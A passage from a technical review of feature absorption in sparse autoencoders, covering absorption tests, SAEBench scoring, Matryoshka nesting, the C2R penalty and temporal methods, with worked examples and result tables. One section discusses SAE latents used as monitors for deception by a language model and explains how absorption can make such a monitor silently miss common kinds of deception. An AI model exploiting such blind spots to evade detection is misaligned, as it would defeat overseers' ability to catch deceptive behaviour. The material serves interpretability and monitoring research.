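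1. Train a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and keep the rest for testing.
2. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the most useful one, and add another if it raises the F1 of a classifier on these latents by more than 0.03. This step allows for feature splitting, so a pair of latents for "l" and "L" doesn't count as a failure.
3. Select the test words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all main latents are silent.
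4. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on those words.
5. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.

The effect in steps 4 and 5 is the drop in

m = logit of the correct letter − average logit of the other 25 letters

where a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. For example, suppose the probe recognises 1,000 S words and the main latents miss 120 of them. If 50 of those pass the last step, the absorption rate is 5%. The other 70 reduce recall but don't count as absorption.

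Chanin and colleagues applied the test to hundreds of SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, and to some of their own for small Qwen and Llama models. They found absorption in every one. Rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs, which fits the derivation. A sparser SAE benefits more from activating one fewer latent, and a wider one has room for more word-specific latents that can absorb the letter.

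A latent can have gaps in its recall for reasons other than absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that in ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's words, and no other latent absorbed the words they missed. These SAEs had no latent that properly represented the letter, so measuring absorption by recall alone would have greatly overstated it.

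The original test probably underestimates absorption, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't count partial absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive, and it misses cases where several latents share the missing direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model answers, so ablating latents at the word itself has little effect.

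### How SAEBench changed the test

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, replaced ablation with a measurement of directions, which works in every layer. If latent i has value aᵢ and unit decoder direction dᵢ, and the probe has unit direction p, the latent contributes

aᵢ (dᵢ · p)

to the first-letter direction. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents and A the total of all positive contributions from other latents. If M is smaller than x · p, the amount of that direction in the activation x, the word's score is

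A / (A + M)

Otherwise it is zero. The SAE's score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

This version measures partial absorption. In the toy example where the child latent supplied 0.78 of the parent's direction and the parent latent 0.22, the score would be 0.78. The original test would not count this case as absorption, because the parent latent still fires. The new score also includes cases where several latents absorb the feature together. SAEBench scores therefore cannot be compared with absorption rates from the original test.

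However, the test no longer shows whether the model uses the absorbed direction. The default settings also count every positive contribution, however small. Suppose the main latents contribute 4, and three unrelated latents contribute 1, 0.2 and −1 because their directions happen to overlap with the probe's. If the reconstruction is perfect, x · p is 4.2, and the main latents account for 95% of it. But the score is 1.2/5.2 = 0.23, because the formula ignores the negative contribution.

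Accidental overlaps like these don't seem to drive the main trend. They should become more common as more latents are active, but Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0. They also confirmed that absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries. Six of the seven SAE types they tested showed this clearly between 4,000 and 65,000 latents, and the Matryoshka SAE was only slightly affected.

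Their results for Pythia-160M followed a substantially different pattern, which they attribute to the model's weaker grasp of spelling and the other concepts in their tests. If a language model barely represents first letters, a poor score may be due to the model as much as the SAE.

### Beyond spelling

The first-letter test covers 26 features, all of them properties of a single token. A low score is some evidence that an SAE handles hierarchies well, but absorption could be more or less common for semantic features. The test also has no parent feature that stays active while its child features change, as a medicine feature might across a text that mentions vaccines and then surgery. Methods that use token order should be most likely to reduce absorption for such parents, so the test may not detect such an improvement.

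*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts. Zhang and colleagues take these from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy by meaning, with kinds of fruit under "fruit". However, their measure compares families with decoder directions, so it can't show whether a latent for fruit fails to activate on "apple".

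Most features have no ready-made labels, which makes absorption hard to find. One possible sign is a pair of latents that affect later layers in similar ways but never fire on the same token. An exploratory search for such pairs in Gemma did not reliably identify absorption. Latents for "Barack" and "Obama", for example, would meet both criteria without any absorption.

### Relying on a latent as a detector

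Absorption is most serious when someone uses a latent to detect something, such as deception by a language model. People usually check what a latent means by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, which can reveal false alarms but not missed cases. In the worked example, the absorbed parent latent has no false alarms, but it misses 20% of the parent's occurrences. With four such children, each active on a different 10% of tokens, it would miss 80%, still without any false alarms.

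Labelled examples would reveal the gap, but where labels exist, a linear probe may detect the concept better than an SAE. On first letters, none of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the linear probes' average F1. Absorption therefore matters most for concepts without labels.

Absorption can also make interventions unreliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma reported by setting one letter's latent to zero and activating another's. The edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption could explain the failures, since setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing and the word-specific latent still encodes the original letter. The researchers didn't check whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

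The derivation also suggests that a parent latent is most likely to miss common child features, because the saving from absorption is proportional to how often the child occurs. A latent for deception might therefore miss a frequent and familiar kind of deception because another latent represents it. Monitoring both latents would catch those cases, but this requires knowing about the second one.

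## Whether extra signals reduce absorption, and what else does

The most direct evidence comes from SAEBench's first-letter test, which Bhalla and colleagues ran on T-SAE and a Matryoshka SAE. The table shows averages and standard deviations.

| Measure | T-SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbed fraction | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.22 ± 0.16 |
| Full absorption | 0.28 ± 0.16 | 0.25 ± 0.17 |
| Main latents per letter | 2.19 ± 1.74 | 1.96 ± 1.18 |

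The first row includes partial absorption. The second counts only words on which the main latents fail and another latent takes over. According to the accompanying text, T-SAE has fewer split features, but the table shows slightly more, equivalent to 57 main latents for the 26 letters, compared with 51.

The temporal loss therefore gave no measurable benefit on this test, and it probably did no harm. If the standard deviations describe the spread across letters, each absorption average has a standard error of about 0.03, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be noise. The table has no SAE without nested blocks, so it doesn't show how much absorption the nesting had already removed from both SAEs.

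### Slow parents and short-lived children

The formula for the T-SAE loss may explain why the test showed no benefit, though this explanation has not been tested experimentally. Suppose a medical text mentions a vaccine on a single token. Four high-level latents, including "medicine", are normally active with equal values on every token, and the latent for "vaccine" is in the low-level block. If "medicine" stays active throughout, neighbouring high-level codes have a cosine similarity of 1. If "vaccine" absorbs it, "medicine" is inactive on that token and the similarity drops to 3/(2√3) = 0.87. In a large batch, this raises the contrastive loss for the pair by a total of about 0.27 over both halves of the loss.

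The pressure remains if the child is also in the high-level block. With the values from the earlier worked example, the cosine similarity between a token with the child and its neighbour is 0.89 for separate latents and 0.67 for absorbed ones.

Temporal agreement thus opposes absorption when the parent persists and the child comes and goes. This effect weakens the longer the child lasts, because the loss is sensitive only to changes between paired tokens. If a child lasts ten tokens, absorption lets the SAE use one fewer latent on each of them, but only two adjacent pairs contain one token with the child and one without. Pairing each token with a random one up to 24 positions back would raise the expected number of such pairs to about 16. Training on the random pairs that Bhalla and colleagues tried might therefore reduce absorption more than training on adjacent ones.

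The loss stops discouraging absorption if the child feature lasts as long as the parent. In a text entirely about vaccines, the absorbed code never changes, so neighbouring tokens match perfectly. The loss may even slightly favour absorption here, because it penalises similarity between different texts. With separate latents, the text would share the "medicine" latent with a text about surgery in the same batch.

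First letters are an even worse case because "starts with S" is usually absent from the neighbouring words. A latent that fires on "short" makes the code less like its neighbours, so the codes would agree better if it didn't fire. Moving the letter latent to the low-level block would also satisfy the contrastive loss, but it would then share a block with many word latents, and nesting would no longer protect it from being absorbed by them. This could explain a small increase in absorption, if the increase is real.

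Some evidence supports this distinction between kinds of parents. Luo and colleagues found that the Persistent SAE's fast latents often respond to letters or substrings, while its slow latents often respond to broad subjects. The first-letter test has only fast parents. However, they also found that T-SAE's high-level and low-level blocks did not differ clearly in how long the signal persisted along their latents' directions. Even for slow parents, the pressure may be too weak to matter.

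A direct test would use a probe for "medicine" on medical passages and measure absorption on tokens that name a vaccine or an operation. The control would be a T-SAE trained on scrambled pairs.

### Memory, labels and pairs

The Persistent SAE could reduce absorption in a different way, because values carried over from earlier tokens don't count towards its sparsity limit. If the "medicine" feature has a value of 1 and a persistence of 0.9, its value is still 0.9 on the next token, even if the encoder activates only "vaccine". The parent feature stays almost fully present without counting towards the limit, so absorbing it would have little benefit. But the median persistence on Pythia-160M is only about 0.13, which would leave 13% of the value on the next token. Luo and colleagues did not measure absorption in their main experiments.

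*Crosscoding Through Time* (2026) introduces temporal crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that learn features across several token positions, and TempBench, a set of synthetic and real tasks that test for temporal structure. The crosscoders beat both ordinary and temporal methods in the two synthetic settings and in two of the four real ones. These results make crosscoders a good candidate for an absorption test, but better detection of temporal structure doesn't imply that general latents have fewer gaps.

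Labels can directly target the gaps that absorption leaves in a latent's activations. If every medical token is labelled "medicine", a classification loss on a latent reserved for that label penalises each medical token where the latent fails to activate. The loss must allow several labels at once, so that a token can be labelled both "medicine" and "vaccine". AlignSAE's alignment loss doesn't allow this, because it makes the slots compete for one correct answer. Its main experiment also couldn't test whether labels prevent absorption, because none of the six kinds of fact it used was a subcategory of another.

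Even a suitable loss would protect only the labelled parents. Using pairs of inputs avoids this limitation if some pairs change the child but keep the parent, because the parent then cancels out and the SAE has nothing to absorb. The benefit depends on how common such pairs are, as the earlier comparison of a poodle and a labrador showed.

### Why nested blocks help

Matryoshka training addresses the cause of absorption without any extra signal. In the earlier worked example, the parent is present on 50% of tokens and the child on 10%, always with the parent. Suppose the first block has room for only the parent's latent. If that latent fires on the child's tokens, the first block fails to reconstruct only the child there, and its squared error averages 0.10 over all tokens. If the latent does not fire on those tokens, the block fails to reconstruct both features, and the error doubles to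 0.20. Absorption still means one fewer active latent on 10% of tokens, but it now increases the first block's error.

But nesting can slightly distort the parent's direction. The first block can't represent the child separately, so it can reduce its error by tilting the parent latent towards the child. The later reconstruction terms reduce this tilt, because it causes errors when the parent occurs alone. With the frequencies above, the sum of the two reconstruction errors is lowest at a tilt of about 7 degrees. With five nested blocks and the child in the second block, the tilt is about 3 degrees.

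Bussmann and colleagues tested nesting on a toy tree of 20 features, where they could compare latents with the true directions. Parent latents in an ordinary SAE stopped activating when their children were active, while those in the Matryoshka SAE stayed active. Only small overlaps between parents and children remained in the Matryoshka SAE.

The same pattern appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent fired on that name instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for names as well as a general latent that still fired on those names.

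On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40 and 65,536 latents, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one main latent per letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. However, it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

The absorption score of 0.05 is far below the 0.22 that Bhalla and colleagues report for their Matryoshka SAE, which had 16,000 latents, an L0 of only 20, and two blocks instead of five. The smaller number of blocks and the lower L0 may each explain some of the difference. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also links lower L0 to higher absorption. Comparing absorption scores across papers is therefore unreliable unless the SAEs have similar settings.

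Nesting also protects a parent only from children in later blocks, so training still encourages absorption within a block. In the toy experiment, Bussmann and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing new block sizes for every batch, so that almost any two latents were sometimes in different blocks. On Gemma, fixed sizes scored slightly better on the evaluation metrics.

### Tied weights

The earlier toy SAEs with tied weights avoided absorption because the absorbed solution would have reconstructed the parent twice and saved no latents.

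However, those SAEs used ReLU with a penalty on the latent values, and a strict TopK rule could undo the benefit. On a token with both features, the absorbed child latent has the value 1.41 and the parent latent has the value 1. If only one latent may be active per token, TopK keeps the child, which reconstructs the token perfectly by itself, and the parent is inactive even though the weights are tied.

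This loophole is harder to use with BatchTopK, which ranks values across the whole batch. The parent latent has the value 1 whether or not the child is present, so any threshold that removes it when the child is present would also remove it when the child is absent. Tied weights might therefore work better with BatchTopK than with TopK, but toy data are much simpler than a language model's activations.

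### Penalising latents that overlap

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, add a penalty called cross-sample consistency regularisation. For each latent i, they find the latent j with the most similar decoder direction. The penalty is the average over latents of

ρ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

where ρ is the cosine between the two directions, with negative values set to zero, and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared values over the batch. Like BatchTopK, C2R compares tokens in a batch but ignores their order, so it uses no extra signal.

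The idea is that the sum of two such lengths can reverse the preference for absorption. In an example batch, the parent occurs alone on 40 tokens and with the child on 10, all at strength 1. The share of the parent's direction that the child latent absorbs is α.

| α | Sum of latent values | ‖Z₁‖ + ‖Z₂‖ | ρ² | C2R penalty for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 10.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 57.2 | 10.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
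| 1 | 54.1 | 10.80 | 0.50 | 5.40 |

The usual sparsity penalty, in the second column, falls as absorption increases. The sum of lengths is higher at full absorption than at none, as Jin and colleagues intend, but it is lowest in between. In general, it rises with α only above

1 / (1 + √(A/B))

where A is the sum of the parent's squared strengths on tokens without the child, and B is the sum of the child's squared strengths. Here A/B is 4, which gives a threshold of one third. Jin and colleagues describe their guarantee as conditional and found that 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs on Gemma met the condition. The median ratio A/B was about 82, which puts the typical threshold at 0.10.

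In this example, the C2R penalty changes mainly because of the factor ρ², which rises from 0 to 0.50 between no absorption and full absorption, while the sum of lengths changes by only about 6%. C2R therefore acts here mainly as a penalty on similar decoder directions, with more weight on active latents. OrtSAE, an earlier method, also penalises similar directions, but without that weighting.

Such a penalty can detect absorption when the true parent and child are perpendicular, because the absorbed child latent is not perpendicular to the parent. It could not have separated the right and wrong dictionaries in the colour-and-shape toy model, because their angles were the same. The penalty could also be harmful if the language model represents "labrador" and "dog" with similar directions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress distinct features with moderately similar directions.

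Each kind of SAE was trained five times on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The output score measures how well the language model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. A score of 1 means the predictions don't change, and 0 means they change as much as they would if the activation were deleted. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

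| Method | Absorption | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.960 |

C2R reduces absorption by about two thirds compared with BatchTopK. In discussing these runs, Jin and colleagues say that C2R has the lowest absorption, but the Matryoshka SAE has little more than half as much as C2R. They acknowledge this elsewhere and argue that C2R offers the better balance because it preserves reconstruction. Its reconstruction advantage over the Matryoshka SAE is small here, at 0.003 on the output score. The intervals for C2R and OrtSAE overlap substantially, so the extra weighting may not matter much.

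The ranking mostly held across other layers, training texts and language models. The Matryoshka SAE had the lowest absorption in five of six settings, including Llama-3-8B, where it scored 0.035 and C2R scored 0.041. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where BatchTopK already scored 0.007, leaving little room for improvement. Doubling the training data on Gemma did not reduce absorption for BatchTopK, which scored 0.215, in line with the earlier derivation.

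C2R takes less compute to train than a Matryoshka SAE with five blocks. Comparing all decoder directions would take a lot of compute, so Jin and colleagues randomly divide the latents into groups of 8,192, search within each group, and apply the penalty only every fifth step. Any two latents are therefore compared in only about one step in forty, but that still amounts to thousands of comparisons during training. C2R's overhead was slightly higher than OrtSAE's, which was below 10%.

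The penalty's weight needs tuning. In a separate set of runs, raising it from 1 to 5 reduced absorption from 0.135 to 0.059 without noticeably changing the output score. A weight of 10 reduced absorption to 0.043 but lowered the output score from 0.963 to 0.952. C2R also reduced absorption when added to other SAEs, from 0.268 to 0.075 for TopK and from 0.061 to 0.052 for OrtSAE. A natural next experiment would be to combine it with Matryoshka blocks, since nesting doesn't protect latents within a block from absorption.

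### Two other meanings of "temporal"

Li and Ren (2025), in *Time-Aware Feature Selection*, introduce Adaptive Temporal Masking. "Temporal" here refers to training steps, although Bhalla and colleagues cite the method as a use of temporal signal against absorption. The method keeps running averages of each latent's size and of how strongly it affects the reconstruction loss, multiplies them into an importance score, and randomly switches off latents with low scores. It doesn't use token order, so it provides little evidence about whether temporal structure in text reduces absorption.

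Adaptive Temporal Masking had an absorption score of 0.007 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.140 for TopK. But it had 3,280 active latents per token, more than the number of dimensions in the activation, while TopK had 40. Absorption lets an SAE use one fewer latent, which makes little difference when so many are active. A JumpReLU SAE with 2,666 active latents scored 0.011, so most of the apparent improvement over TopK probably comes from the difference in sparsity. Li and Ren also trained all the SAEs on only five million tokens, a hundredth of the number used in the main Matryoshka and C2R experiments.

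In image generation, time can mean the order of denoising steps. *TA-SAE*, presented at ICML in 2026, studies activations from FLUX.1-dev, a model that turns noise into an image. It defines "temporal feature absorption" as a change in a latent's meaning from one stage of denoising to another. For example, a latent might represent fur early on and grass later. When different latents represent the same concept at different stages, this is called "temporal feature splitting".

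The proposed trajectory-aware SAE learns one dictionary for all denoising steps and gives each latent its own persistence coefficient. Training pushes persistent latents to stay stable between neighbouring steps and lets others change quickly. The method reduced both temporal failures while keeping standard measures of SAE quality about the same. This is evidence that a temporal signal can stabilise what latents mean, but not that it prevents absorption, because a latent can keep one meaning throughout denoising and still be inactive whenever a more specific latent is active.
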